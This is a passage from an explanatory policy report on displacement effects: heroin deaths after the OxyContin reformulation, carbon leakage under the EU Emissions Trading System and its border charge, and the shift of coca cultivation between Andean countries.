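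They calculate that the reformulation caused as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The national heroin death rate doubled in those years, and their model implies that it would have risen by 21 per cent without the reformulation. This figure is less secure than the comparison between states, because it requires an estimate for a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no real state came close to that.

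In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) fitted a curve with one break to each national series, tried every break date from 2009 to 2011, and kept the date that fitted best. The best date was August 2010, the month OxyContin was reformulated, for the amount of oxycodone that doctors prescribed, and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the authorities track had a significant downward break at that time, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely cause.

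Neither team found a fall in total deaths. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. But they found only that the trend in combined deaths did not change significantly, which is weaker evidence than showing that it stayed the same. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for all overdoses suggest an increase but are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall.

### When the substitute is deadlier

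A death by one method is as bad as a death by another, so death counts measure the product of the leakage rate and relative harm, L × h. The share of the benefit that survived, 1 − L × h, was about 86 per cent for British gas from 1964 to 1973, or 52 per cent on the less favourable comparison of 1958 with 1977. For OxyContin it was roughly zero.

The product can reach 1 even if most people don't switch. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15 per cent of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, against 0.5 per cent of people who use heroin, which makes h 3.3. If 1,000 people stop misusing painkillers, 1.5 fewer of them die each year. If 300 of them take up heroin, 1.5 of those 300 die each year, which cancels the gain. If 400 do, the policy causes more deaths than it prevents, even though the other 600 have given up opioids altogether.

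Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis surveyed people in drug treatment about how they had responded to the new pill, which gives some idea of how many switched. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 per cent of that third had chosen heroin, or 23 per cent of the total. With h at 3.3, that much switching would cancel about three-quarters of the benefit.

These numbers do not quite fit the comparison between states. A fall of one percentage point in misuse means about 1,000 fewer people misusing OxyContin per 100,000 people, and Alpert and colleagues found 3.1 more heroin deaths for each such fall. At a death rate of 0.5 per cent, that would take about 620 new heroin users, not 230. People new to heroin may have died at well above the average rate, since they could not judge the strength of what they bought. The survey of misuse may also have missed many of the people who gave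 up OxyContin. In the states with high earlier misuse, admissions for heroin treatment rose far more than heroin deaths did, which suggests that heroin use rose a lot as well as becoming more dangerous.

The value of h is uncertain for other reasons. People who crushed OxyContin probably ran a higher risk than the average person who misuses painkillers. If their yearly risk was 0.3 per cent, heroin was only 1.7 times as dangerous for them, and 60 per cent would have had to switch to cancel the benefit. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, raises h. Dealers began mixing it into heroin on a large scale around 2013. If it doubled heroin's risk to 1 per cent a year, the benefit would have been cancelled if only 15 per cent of people had switched. The harm from displacement can therefore grow years after the original switch, even if nobody else switches.

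### Later effects and disputes over the cause

Fentanyl may also be part of the displacement. Alpert and colleagues found some evidence that by 2013, deaths from synthetic opioids had risen more in states where OxyContin misuse had been high before the reformulation. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states for longer and concluded that the new pill had caused illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. If so, counting only the people who switched in 2010 understates the damage, because a larger market can reach people who never took OxyContin. Powell, Alpert and Pacula (2019) also reported that hepatitis C infections, which spread through shared needles, had increased about three times as fast in states with above-average misuse before the reformulation as in other states.

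The long-run effect could still be better. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Alpert cautions that fewer people may start misusing opioids if the pills are harder to misuse, which would eventually reduce the number who move on to heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that this could prevent only about 120 deaths a year nationwide. They also note that deaths among heroin users occur on average 5 to 10 years after they start using, so the harm from the original switch could continue for a decade or more.

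Some researchers doubt that the reformulation was the main cause. Wilson Compton and colleagues argued in 2016 that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, an interview study, describes the research on causes as mixed. Alpert and colleagues agree that heroin deaths rose slowly from 2007, but reply that this does not explain the sharp upturn in 2010. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, raises the possibility that general cuts in prescribing also pushed people towards heroin and fentanyl. Such cuts could explain Alpert and colleagues' result only if they had their greatest effect in the states with the most OxyContin misuse and began at about the same time as the reformulation.

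Florida's crackdown on pill mills is the most plausible rival explanation for the rise in heroin deaths, since people from other states had travelled there to buy opioids. Most of the crackdown took effect in the second half of 2011, a year after heroin deaths began rising, so it did not start the displacement, though it may have added to it. Evans and colleagues found that between August 2010 and the end of 2014 these deaths rose 4.5-fold in the states that had probably relied on Florida's clinics and 3.5-fold elsewhere. They estimate that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the first group.

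*Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, a more recent paper on Canada's debate over making abuse-deterrent pills compulsory, casts doubt on how much they could achieve even if nobody switched to another drug. The new pills did reduce snorting and injecting, but most Canadian opioid deaths had not involved taking the pills in those ways. If a measure can prevent only a small share of the harm, even a little displacement could make it do more harm than good.

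### Why the outcomes differed

Suicidal crises are usually short, according to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, and people who get through one with help often do not have another. Delay alone can therefore save a life. Opioid dependence lasts much longer, and withdrawal gives people a reason to find a replacement within days. In Cicero and Ellis's survey, only 3 per cent said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether. This contrast fits Blattman and colleagues' suggestion that displacement depends on whether the motive outlasts the obstacle.

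Other means of suicide remained available in Britain throughout, so physical access to a substitute cannot be the whole explanation either. Clarke thinks that people found the alternatives more difficult, painful or distasteful. Gunnell and colleagues similarly argue that the effect of removing a method depends on how popular it was and whether the person finds any other acceptable. Heroin was a much closer substitute for OxyContin. It acts on the body in a similar way, and its price per pure gram, adjusted for inflation, had fallen from over $3,000 in 1981 to under $500 in 2012. Heroin also had sellers who stood to profit from the switch, whereas nobody in Britain stood to profit when household gas became safe. By 2010, Mexican trafficking groups had spread from the big cities into suburbs and rural areas, where customers could order heroin by telephone for delivery.

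The OxyContin data allow a partial test of how much the supply of a substitute matters. Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups by whether they had received a lot of oxycodone before 2010 and whether they already had many heroin deaths, which the researchers took as a sign that heroin was easy to find. After the reformulation, combined opioid and heroin deaths grew more slowly in three of the groups, but not in the fourth, where both oxycodone and heroin had been plentiful. Among the states with a lot of oxycodone, the difference between those with more heroin and those with less was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

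Unlike the policing experiments, this comparison varies the availability of alternatives while keeping the drug and the intervention the same. It suggests that even people with a lasting motive switch less when the substitute is hard to get. But heroin markets were not randomly assigned to states, and states with many heroin deaths may have differed in other ways, such as in how many people injected drugs. The advantage of the states with less heroin also became less clear when Evans and colleagues added the years from 2013, after fentanyl had arrived.

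The two cases also differed in how dangerous the substitute was. If people lose access to a highly lethal means of suicide, more of them survive an attempt even if some try another way, so h can be below 1. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* describes such a gain after the country restricted dangerous pesticides. Deaths by another method rose, but by much less than poisonings fell. With OxyContin, h was above 1, so even a minority of users switching could undo the benefit.

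The breadth of a measure may matter too. Household gas became safe for nearly everyone, whereas Purdue changed one brand of one opioid. When England required steering-column locks only on new cars, thieves turned to older ones. Clarke recalls that Germany required them on all cars, and that thefts fell at once and stayed down. Alpert and colleagues suggest restricting opioids and their substitutes together, or treating dependence so that fewer people look for a substitute. Restricting them together would be hard. Germany could order owners to fit locks to their old cars, but heroin was already illegal, and regulators couldn't reach its sellers.

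## Carbon pricing in one region and emissions elsewhere

Governments that put a price on carbon dioxide cannot charge factories in other countries for their emissions. The best-studied scheme is the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005. Power stations, heavy industry and airlines must hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of permits and lowers the limit every year, and trading between companies sets the price. The system covers about 40 per cent of the EU's emissions, and the EU produces less than 8 per cent of the world's (Böning, Di Nino and Folger, 2023, *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*). The system's effect on the climate therefore depends heavily on how emissions elsewhere respond.

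Unlike displaced crime or drug use, a displaced tonne of carbon dioxide always does the same damage as the one it replaces, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere. A carbon price can therefore increase climate damage only if the leakage rate exceeds 100 per cent.

When steel production moves abroad, the effect on emissions depends on which mill takes it over, because some mills emit far more than others. Suppose a European mill cuts production and saves 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a foreign mill that emits three times as much per tonne of steel makes up half the lost output, it adds 150 tonnes, so leakage is 150 per cent even though only half the production moved. Böning and colleagues calculate a difference of this size for electricity and gas supply, which emits more than three times as much per unit of production in the United States as in the EU.

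### How emissions move abroad

Carbon leakage happens most directly through lost market share. If a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide costs €80 and making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes, the carbon price adds €160 to the cost of that steel. If a European mill raises its price, it will lose some customers to foreign mills. If it absorbs the cost, it earns less and may cut production. Either way, foreign mills sell more and emit more. High transport costs and customers' loyalty to a particular supplier or quality of steel limit this shift.

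Investment responds slowly to a carbon price. A company that has already paid for a mill in Europe may keep it running for decades but build its next one in a country that doesn't charge for emissions. Emissions then move abroad as old plants close and new ones open, without any factory relocating.

Fuel prices can raise emissions even in countries that don't trade with the region at all. When Europeans burn less oil, gas and coal, world prices fall, and people elsewhere burn more. Every tonne of fuel that the region stops burning either stays in the ground or goes to somebody else, so the leakage rate through this channel depends on how producers and other customers respond to the lower price. In a simple market with one fuel,

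L = (d × f) / (d × f + s)

Here f is the share of the world's fuel burned outside the region. When the price falls by 1 per cent, demand there rises by d per cent and world production falls by s per cent. If f is 0.9, d is 0.5 and s is 1, leakage is 31 per cent. It falls to 20 per cent if more countries join and f drops to 0.5. If producers extract the same amount whatever the price, s is 0 and leakage is 100 per cent.

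Real fuel markets are more complicated, because coal, oil and gas differ in carbon content and in how easily they can be transported. According to Böning and colleagues, the European Commission estimated leakage from the EU at around 8 per cent and attributed most of it to the fuel channel.

### Cleaner technology and copied policies

A carbon price can also reduce emissions outside the region, much as crime prevention can reduce crime on streets it does not cover. If European steelmakers develop a way of making steel without coal, mills elsewhere may adopt it. Where emitting carbon is free, though, they have little reason to switch unless the new method is also cheaper or better. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a systematic review, found no suitable after-the-fact evidence on this effect, perhaps because new technology takes so long to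 spread.

Other governments may also copy the policy. Winters (2026), in *The EU might weaken its landmark climate law*, reports that the EU's system has influenced schemes from California to South Korea. By 2025 there were 38 emissions trading systems, covering about 23 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Some of these governments might have priced carbon anyway, so the count does not show how much the EU contributed. None of the leakage estimates below includes the EU's influence on other governments. If the EU cut its emissions by a tenth and a quarter of that cut leaked, this influence would only need to reduce the rest of the world's emissions by about 0.2 per cent to make up for the loss.

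### Shifts within a region

Under a fixed cap, emissions can also move within the region, which economists call the waterbed effect. Suppose Germany closes a coal-fired power station that emitted 5 million tonnes a year. Its owner then needs 5 million fewer permits a year. If the EU still issues the same number, the price of a permit drops a little and companies in Poland or Spain use the spare ones. Leakage within the system is then 100 per cent because the cap has not changed.

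When a German power station closes, Germany could cancel the permits this frees so that they aren't used to cover emissions elsewhere. The EU also has a reserve that takes permits off the market when companies hold a large surplus, so some of the spare ones may go unused. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed that the reserve take in 12 per cent of the surplus instead of 24, as Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports. That would leave more permits in circulation, so a national measure such as closing a power station would probably achieve less.

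Emissions can also shift to uncovered firms in the same region. Many schemes exempt small emitters, and two studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed found that this favours smaller, dirtier firms. A scheme limited to electricity can push up power prices and lead households and businesses to burn fuel themselves. In theory, a scheme can also reduce emissions from uncovered industries, because they may have less labour and capital to expand with if regulated industries attract both to clean up their plants.

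### Forecasts from economic models

Most estimates of the leakage rate come from models that compare simulated emissions with and without a carbon price. Chen and colleagues collected 217 such estimates from 25 studies. The estimates ranged from −8 per cent, meaning that emissions elsewhere fell slightly, to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. The studies cover different regions and industries, so the mean is not a forecast for any real scheme.

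The estimated leakage rate was 4.7 percentage points lower when a carbon price covered a further 10 per cent of the world's emissions. Leakage also depends on which countries take part. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the EU's effort, because China is both a huge market and a large producer of carbon-intensive goods. Another study emphasised fuel exporters, whose participation would reduce leakage through fuel prices.

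Estimates also depended on the type of model. General equilibrium models simulate a whole economy, with prices, production and trade adjusting together, while other models cover a single industry or the energy sector. After accounting for coverage, the carbon price and measures against leakage, Chen and colleagues found leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower in general equilibrium models than in the others. Two earlier reviews had found the reverse, so the difference may depend more on which other models each review included than on general equilibrium itself.

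Measures to prevent leakage, such as a carbon charge on imports, lowered the estimated leakage rate by only about 9 percentage points. Most of these measures address competition between producers but not world fuel prices.

### Measurements after the fact

Studies of what companies actually did have mostly found less leakage. In 2020, Verde reviewed the econometric research on the EU's system and, as Böning and colleagues describe it, found no general evidence that the system had harmed competitiveness or caused leakage. He cautioned that most of the studies covered no years after 2012.

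Chen and colleagues pooled later studies too, including some from the United States, China and Japan, and left out those with a medium or high risk of bias.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions shifted within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
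| Investment outside the scheme | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

A positive number suggests leakage, but none of these numbers is a leakage rate, and the units differ between rows. Only the effect on investment is statistically significant. It shows that money moved, but not how many tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions moved as a result.

The electricity result is less certain, but it is consistent with model forecasts, including one of 45 per cent leakage from California's scheme. Power companies can buy electricity from neighbouring states over existing lines, without building or moving anything. When a cap applied to power stations in the north-eastern United States, gas-fired plants in neighbouring states supplied much of the replacement electricity. Gas emits less than coal, so total emissions could still fall.

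Results for companies with sites both inside and outside a carbon pricing scheme vary by region. In China's regional pilot schemes, regulated firms shifted emissions to sister firms that the schemes did not cover. A study of 1,122 companies, 261 of them covered by the EU's scheme, found no such shift between 2007 and 2014. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies reduced emissions at unregulated sites as well as regulated ones, the clearest case of diffusion of benefits among these studies.

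#### Where companies build

*Environmental Policy and Investment Location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2022), a working paper that became a journal article in 2025, studied new plants that companies in the EU's emissions trading system built at home or abroad between 2005 and 2012. Earlier studies had mostly treated all firms in an industry as equally polluting. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti instead estimated how much each of 4,083 firms relied on energy, and used this to estimate what a new plant would emit and pay for carbon in each country. They then estimated how these expected costs affected which country firms chose, allowing for distance, language, the size of the economy and lasting differences between countries.

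Firms were less likely to build where they expected to pay more for carbon. The effect was no longer statistically significant when industry averages replaced the figures for each firm, so studies based on averages may have missed real leakage.

The amounts were small, however. If the average permit price over the period had been €30 instead of €13.52, firms would have invested about €443 million less in the area, or roughly 1 per cent of their investment there. Emissions could have risen by a larger proportion, because the researchers estimate that the same investment can produce up to 15 times as much carbon dioxide in a country with cheap coal and oil and no carbon price. At that extreme, moving 1 per cent of new capacity abroad would add as much carbon dioxide there as 15 per cent of new capacity would have emitted in Europe.

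#### What Europe imports

Companies can also keep their factories where they are and buy carbon-intensive materials from abroad. *Carbon Leakage through Supply Chain Adjustments* (Wang, 2025) tested this with data on 29 European countries. Economic growth can raise both carbon prices and imports, so the study used sudden price movements around carbon policy announcements, which other economic news is unlikely to explain. After an announcement that tightened policy, carbon-intensive imports from eight emerging economies, including China, India and Turkey, rose as a share of all the inputs European industries used. The increase peaked at about 0.2 percentage points after two years and then disappeared.

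The timing suggests buying abroad was a stopgap while firms adapted. But carbon-intensive industries responded no more than others, which is odd if the carbon price was the reason firms bought abroad. Wang suggests the effect spread through supply chains. She did not measure emissions, and she cites a study of French manufacturers that found regulated firms had reduced their emissions without outsourcing.

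#### Rising emissions outside the EU

Böning and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in their paper for the European Central Bank. Using data on 34 industries in 44 countries and regions, they examined how emissions changed after 2005, and how that change differed between industries of the kind the EU regulates and other industries, and between the EU and the rest of the world. In their main analysis, regulated industries' emissions fell by about 6 per cent in the EU relative to the same industries elsewhere. Outside the EU, emissions from these industries rose by about 5 per cent relative to other industries. The researchers took this as evidence of leakage, and they stated in their summary that the rise abroad more than cancelled the fall in Europe.

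Unlike the fall in Europe, the rise elsewhere has no comparison group. Anything that made heavy industry grow faster than other industries after 2005 would produce the same result, and China was rapidly building steelworks, cement plants and power stations at the time. The implied leakage is also implausibly large. If the EU has 8 per cent of these emissions, a 5 per cent rise everywhere else is nearly ten times as many tonnes as a 6 per cent fall in the EU. Displacement can hardly explain such a ratio, just as it can hardly explain nine extra crimes for each one prevented in Bogotá.

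Another reason for doubt is that the researchers found similar leakage in every regulated industry except oil refining and coke. They found it even in electricity, where a power station in China or the United States cannot supply a European one's customers. Relocated factories would use some extra electricity, but probably not enough to match the shift in metals or cement. The rise outside the EU was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers let the effect vary with an industry's previous emissions. If some of the rise was leakage, the comparison overstates the cut in Europe, because displaced emissions increased the control group's total.

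#### Why models and measurements disagree

Part of the gap arises because each method misses some kinds of leakage. A lower world oil price affects regulated and unregulated firms alike, so comparing the two cannot reveal leakage through fuel prices. Many models assume that capital cannot cross borders, so they exclude the shift in investment that researchers have since observed. Overall leakage could therefore be higher even when measured leakage in trade is low.

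Leakage is also hard to detect in total emissions, because the rest of the world is so large. In the earlier example, where the EU cuts its emissions by a tenth and a quarter of the cut leaks, emissions elsewhere rise by only about 0.2 per cent. An ordinary change in economic growth or the weather could hide a rise that small, just as normal variation in crime can hide displaced crime in a large neighbouring area.

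### Why low leakage may not last

The EU's early experience is weak evidence about a stricter policy. Permits were cheap for most of the period researchers have studied, and the price fell as low as €0.72 in 2007. By 2021 it had reached about $80, twelve times the price in 2016. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti's forecast for a permit price of €30 already goes beyond the prices in their data, and a forecast for €80 would be more speculative.

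A higher carbon price does not necessarily raise the leakage rate, because it increases both the emissions that move abroad and those that the region prevents. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the leakage rate was about 0.2 percentage points lower for each additional dollar in the carbon price. A low price does not guarantee low leakage either. The price in China's pilot schemes averaged about $5 a tonne, and researchers found investment moving away within three years. Firms can presumably move to another Chinese province more easily than they can leave Europe.

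#### The effect of free permits

The EU also gave free permits to the industries most exposed to foreign competition to keep them from leaving, so these industries paid for few of their emissions. The Brussels think tank Bruegel reports that free permits covered more than 90 per cent of industrial emissions. Suppose the steel mill in the earlier example receives free permits for four-fifths of its emissions. It then pays €32 per tonne of steel instead of €160, so it has much less reason to move. It still saves €80 for each tonne of emissions it cuts, because it can sell the spare permit or buy one fewer.

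Free permits discourage a company from relocating only if it loses them when it leaves. According to Huxiu's *欧盟修订碳市场规则* (2026), a Chinese report on the European Commission's July 2026 proposal, companies that move capacity out of the EU would have to return permits.

Even when free permits prevent leakage, they can keep steel prices from rising much, which gives builders and carmakers little reason to use less steel or switch to something cleaner. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti note that power companies have halved their emissions since 2005, while cement and steel producers, who received four-fifths of their permits free, have barely reduced theirs. Free permits may explain only part of this difference, because emissions are also harder to cut in cement and steel than in power generation.

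It isn't clear that companies needed this many free permits. In D'Arcangelo and Galeotti's model, abolishing free permits between 2005 and 2012 would have reduced investment in the area by only €73 million, or 0.17 per cent. The EU was giving away about 2 billion permits a year, worth some €27 billion at the average price, though not all of them were meant to prevent relocation. The firms the EU considered most at risk were less sensitive to the carbon price than the others. Bruegel cites an estimate that 15 industries made €26–46 billion in windfall profits between 2008 and 2019. To the extent that these profits came from charging customers for permits the industries had received free, foreign competition cannot have been very strong.

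These findings weaken the argument that free permits kept leakage low. However, the findings come from years when permits cost much less than they do now, and a mill that could absorb €27 per tonne of steel might not survive €160.

#### How quickly plants can move

Steelworks and cement plants are expensive to build, their products are heavy, and the plants benefit from being close to suppliers and customers. If a company decided in 2010 not to replace a furnace due to close in 2030, a study that ends in 2012 would not include the effect of that decision. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti partly avoid this problem by studying new plants, but their study covers only eight years.

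Research on German companies fits the idea that heavy industry is slow to leave. Only a small group of firms significantly increased their investment outside Europe, and they were in industries with less equipment to move, not the ones the EU had classed as at risk. Wang's results suggest the opposite, since the increase in imports faded after two years instead of growing. But a company can replace a supplier faster than a steelworks, so the two kinds of leakage could change differently over time.

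### The EU's border charge

The EU plans to replace free permits with a charge on imports, called the carbon border adjustment mechanism. An importer pays the EU's carbon price on the emissions from making the goods, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The table continues the invented example, with a permit price of €80, 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and a foreign mill that pays no carbon price at home.

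| Carbon cost per tonne of steel | European mill, sold in the EU | Foreign mill, sold in the EU | European mill, sold abroad | Foreign mill, sold abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | €160 | €0 | €160 | €0 |
| Four-fifths of permits free | €32 | €0 | €32 | €0 |
| Border charge, no free permits | €160 | €160 | €160 | €0 |

For steel sold in the EU, the border charge removes the advantage of moving production abroad and keeps the full carbon cost in the price. It also gives other governments a reason to price carbon. If the foreign mill's government charged €80 a tonne for carbon, the mill would still pay €160 on steel for Europe, but the money would go to its own government.

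European mills are worse off in markets outside the EU than they were with free permits. Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) compared four remedies for exporters: refunds of their carbon costs, extra free permits, a slower withdrawal of free permits in selected industries, and subsidies for cleaner plants. Refunds and free permits would keep exporters competitive but could weaken their incentive to cut emissions.

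Companies can also avoid a charge on steel by importing products made of steel. In 2026, the EU began applying the border charge to steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, but not to most finished and semi-finished products. A manufacturer in Europe therefore pays more for its steel, while a competitor abroad can use cheaper steel and ship the product to Europe without paying the charge. Böning and colleagues warned of this gap in 2023.

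On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism to 417 products with a high steel or aluminium content, starting in January 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists three tests for including a product: carbon makes up at least 5 per cent of its cost, imports make up at least 10 per cent of the EU market, and its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The annual value of the imports covered would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to adopt the deal formally.

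The European Commission's July proposal would end free permits in 2038 instead of 2034 for industries under the border charge. Because the EU phases in the charge as it withdraws the permits, importers would also start paying the full amount four years later. The proposal was still under negotiation in November, when Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported on a leaked compromise intended to shield industry from rising carbon costs. If the EU adopts the 2038 date, researchers will have to wait more than a decade to measure leakage from a carbon price that Europe's heavy industry pays in full.

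## Coca eradication in the Andes

Almost all cocaine comes from coca leaf grown in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia. For decades, governments there have destroyed coca fields and intercepted shipments, often with American money and equipment, while critics have argued that the trade simply moves elsewhere. *Balloon effects in coca crops in the Andean region (1990-2009)*, by Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España, quotes the economist Peter Reuter's summary of this view, that the trade is displaced "with no more than temporary inconvenience to the participants". According to *Illicit crop cultivation*, a summary by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the world's coca fields covered a record 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost three times the area of a decade earlier. Eradication has not got rid of coca, but it is harder to establish whether that is because the coca moved.

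### Shifts between countries

In 1990, Peru and Bolivia grew about four-fifths of the region's coca. Ten years later, Colombia grew almost three-quarters of it.

| Hectares of coca | Colombia | Peru and Bolivia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 40,100 | 171,600 | 211,700 |
| 2000 | 163,300 | 58,000 | 221,300 |
| 2010 | 62,000 | 92,100 | 154,100 |
| 2024 | 261,000 | about 124,000 | 385,100 |

The figures up to 2010 are UN estimates that Raffo López and colleagues compiled. For 2024, the total comes from UNODC and Colombia's area from McDermott and Garcia (2026), *Can A New President's Hard-Line Approach Stop the Spread of Coca*. The 2024 figure for Peru and Bolivia is the total minus Colombia's area.

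During the 1990s, the area under coca fell by 113,600 hectares in Peru and Bolivia and rose by 123,200 hectares in Colombia. If all of Colombia's increase was displaced from the other two countries, the leakage rate was 1.08. Over the next decade, Colombia's area fell by 101,300 hectares while the other two countries added 34,100, so the leakage rate was at most 0.34. The balloon analogy therefore fits the first decade much better than the second.

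Enforcement explains part of these shifts. Peru's air force attacked smuggling flights in the 1990s, and Bolivia roughly halved its crop between 1998 and 2001 through aggressive eradication. From 2000, the American-backed Plan Colombia increased aerial herbicide spraying. But coca also spread in Colombia because farmers had lost income from coffee, and because guerrillas and paramilitaries used the trade to fund their war. In Bolivia, growers' protests against eradication helped the crop recover after 2000, and it might have recovered even without the spraying in Colombia.

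Since 2010, coca cultivation has increased both in Colombia and in Peru and Bolivia combined, which displacement alone cannot explain. Confirmado's *Los cultivos de hoja de coca en Bolivia se incrementaron* (2026) reports that Bolivia's area grew again in 2025, from 34,000 to 36,400 hectares. Vicent Fernández's *Record Coca Crops in Bolivia Feed a Growing Global Cocaine Demand* (2026) links the expansion to demand for cocaine, since Bolivia's legal market for coca leaf has not kept pace. Peru's crop, by contrast, has shrunk for three years in a row, according to LatinNews' *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (2026).

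Coca area is also an imperfect measure of cocaine output. In 2023, Colombia's coca area grew by 10 per cent but its potential cocaine output grew by 53 per cent, according to UNODC's *Colombia potential cocaine production increased by 53 per cent in 2023*. Colombia's president disputed the method behind the output figure, and the dispute delayed the next survey by 18 months. If yields were already rising after 2000, the fall in Colombia's coca area overstates the fall in its cocaine output. The area estimates are uncertain too. For 2000, the US government put Colombia's coca at 136,200 hectares, 27,100 fewer than the UN did. The difference is nearly half the combined coca area of Peru and Bolivia that year.

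### How prices bring in new growers

When a government destroys coca, the shortage raises the price of leaf, which encourages farmers elsewhere to plant more. Economists expect this to replace nearly all the lost crop, because leaf makes up so little of what cocaine users pay. Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon?*, reports that leaf cost about $3 a kilogram in Peru's main growing valley in January 1995. A kilogram of coca paste, the crude product that laboratories refine into cocaine, takes between 120 and 200 kilograms of leaf, which would have cost $360–600. If cocaine sold for an illustrative $100,000 a kilogram on American streets, doubling the price of leaf would raise the street price by only about half a per cent. Traffickers can therefore pay farmers much more, or finance new fields, and lose hardly any customers.

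The formula for carbon leakage through fuel prices applies here with supply and demand swapped:

L = (s × f) / (s × f + d)

Here f is the share of the world's coca that grows outside the region where the government destroys it. When the price of leaf rises by 1 per cent, growers outside the region produce s per cent more and traffickers buy d per cent less. If users buy 0.5 per cent less cocaine for each 1 per cent rise in the street price, and leaf accounts for 0.5 per cent of that price, d is only 0.0025. If f is 0.5 and s is 0.1, leakage is 95 per cent, even though growers elsewhere respond weakly to the price.

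This result depends on dealers adding a fixed sum to what they pay. If every dealer in the chain added a fixed percentage instead, the street price would double whenever the leaf price did, d would be 0.5, and leakage would be only 9 per cent. Fixed sums seem more realistic, because during 1995 the price of leaf in Peru's main valley fell by 87 per cent and later recovered, while American street prices stayed fairly stable.

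Growers elsewhere also need land, labour and a reason to take the risk. *Estimating the Causal Effect of Forced Eradication on Coca Cultivation* (Reyes, 2011) cites estimates that coca earns about twice the expected profit of the next best legal crop. Colombia had many poor farmers and large areas outside state control. Reyes also describes a study by Joshua Angrist and Adriana Kugler, who found that after Colombia's supply from Peru and Bolivia dried up in 1994, self-employment income rose in the parts of Colombia that traditionally grew coca.

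Farmers may even respond to eradication by planting more on their own land. A farmer who expects to lose a third of the crop can keep the same harvest by planting 50% more.

New growers do not always make up the loss quickly. In 2025, opium poppy fields covered 63 per cent less land worldwide than in 2022, the last year before Afghanistan enforced a ban. The price mechanism should apply to opium too, since farmers receive a small part of what heroin users pay, but the formula does not show how long a market takes to settle. Traders may have sold stocks from earlier harvests, which would keep prices from rising as much and delay planting elsewhere.

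### The air bridge from Peru to Colombia

In the 1980s, Colombian traffickers bought coca paste in Peru and Bolivia and flew it home in small planes to process into cocaine. Late in the decade, the United States began a campaign to break this "air bridge". Its radar stations and surveillance aircraft located suspicious flights, and South American air forces forced them to land or shot them down. The campaign intensified in 1995 and ended in April 2001, after Peru's air force shot down a plane carrying American missionaries and killed a woman and her baby daughter.

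The campaign made smuggling by air less attractive. A pilot's fee for one load rose from about $30,000 in 1994 to about $180,000 in 1997. For loads of 800 to 2,500 pounds, the sizes reported in the late 1980s, the increase comes to only $130–410 per kilogram. This is small compared with the street price, so traffickers could absorb it, but it still gave them a reason to buy leaf closer to home.

Unlike destroying crops, intercepting shipments left Peruvian farmers with their coca leaf but took away many of their buyers, so the price fell from $3 a kilogram in January 1995 to $0.40 in September. American estimates show that the area under coca in Peru shrank by 81,200 hectares between 1995 and 2000, from 115,300 to 34,100, while the area in Colombia grew by a similar 85,300 hectares, from 50,900 to 136,200.

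Friesendorf nevertheless thinks the balloon image is misleading, partly because it suggests a single cause. A fungus destroyed an estimated 30 per cent of the coca in Peru's main valley in the early 1990s. In 1995, Colombian police arrested the leaders of the Cali cartel, which probably controlled most of the smuggling by air. Smaller gangs took over, and many could not afford to fly to Peru, so they got Colombian farmers to plant coca. Colombia's coca crop had also begun to expand before the main phase of the air campaign. And coca moved to Colombia even though the country was spraying more of it than ever before.

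The fall in Peruvian coca prices helps to separate these causes. The fungus made coca leaf scarcer, which should have raised its price, so a loss of buyers explains the fall better. The arrests in Cali may have contributed to that loss along with the air campaign. Friesendorf concludes that some coca would have moved anyway, but more slowly and on a smaller scale.

The trade also changed in ways that the area under coca doesn't measure. Peruvians and Bolivians began making more cocaine themselves instead of selling paste to Colombians. Cocaine's share of the coca products that police seized in Bolivia rose from 9 per cent in 1994 to 61 per cent in 1995, although seizures also depend on where the police look. Some traffickers switched to rivers, roads and the Pacific, while others flew at night, below radar coverage, or through Brazil and Ecuador. Criminologists would say that the crime was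 displaced to new methods and perpetrators as well as new places.

Coca may also have done more harm per hectare after cultivation moved from Peru to Colombia. In Colombia, it helped to finance armed groups in a civil war, and Friesendorf argues that the air campaign made that war harder to end. If so, the campaign could have done net harm even if it permanently eliminated some of the coca.

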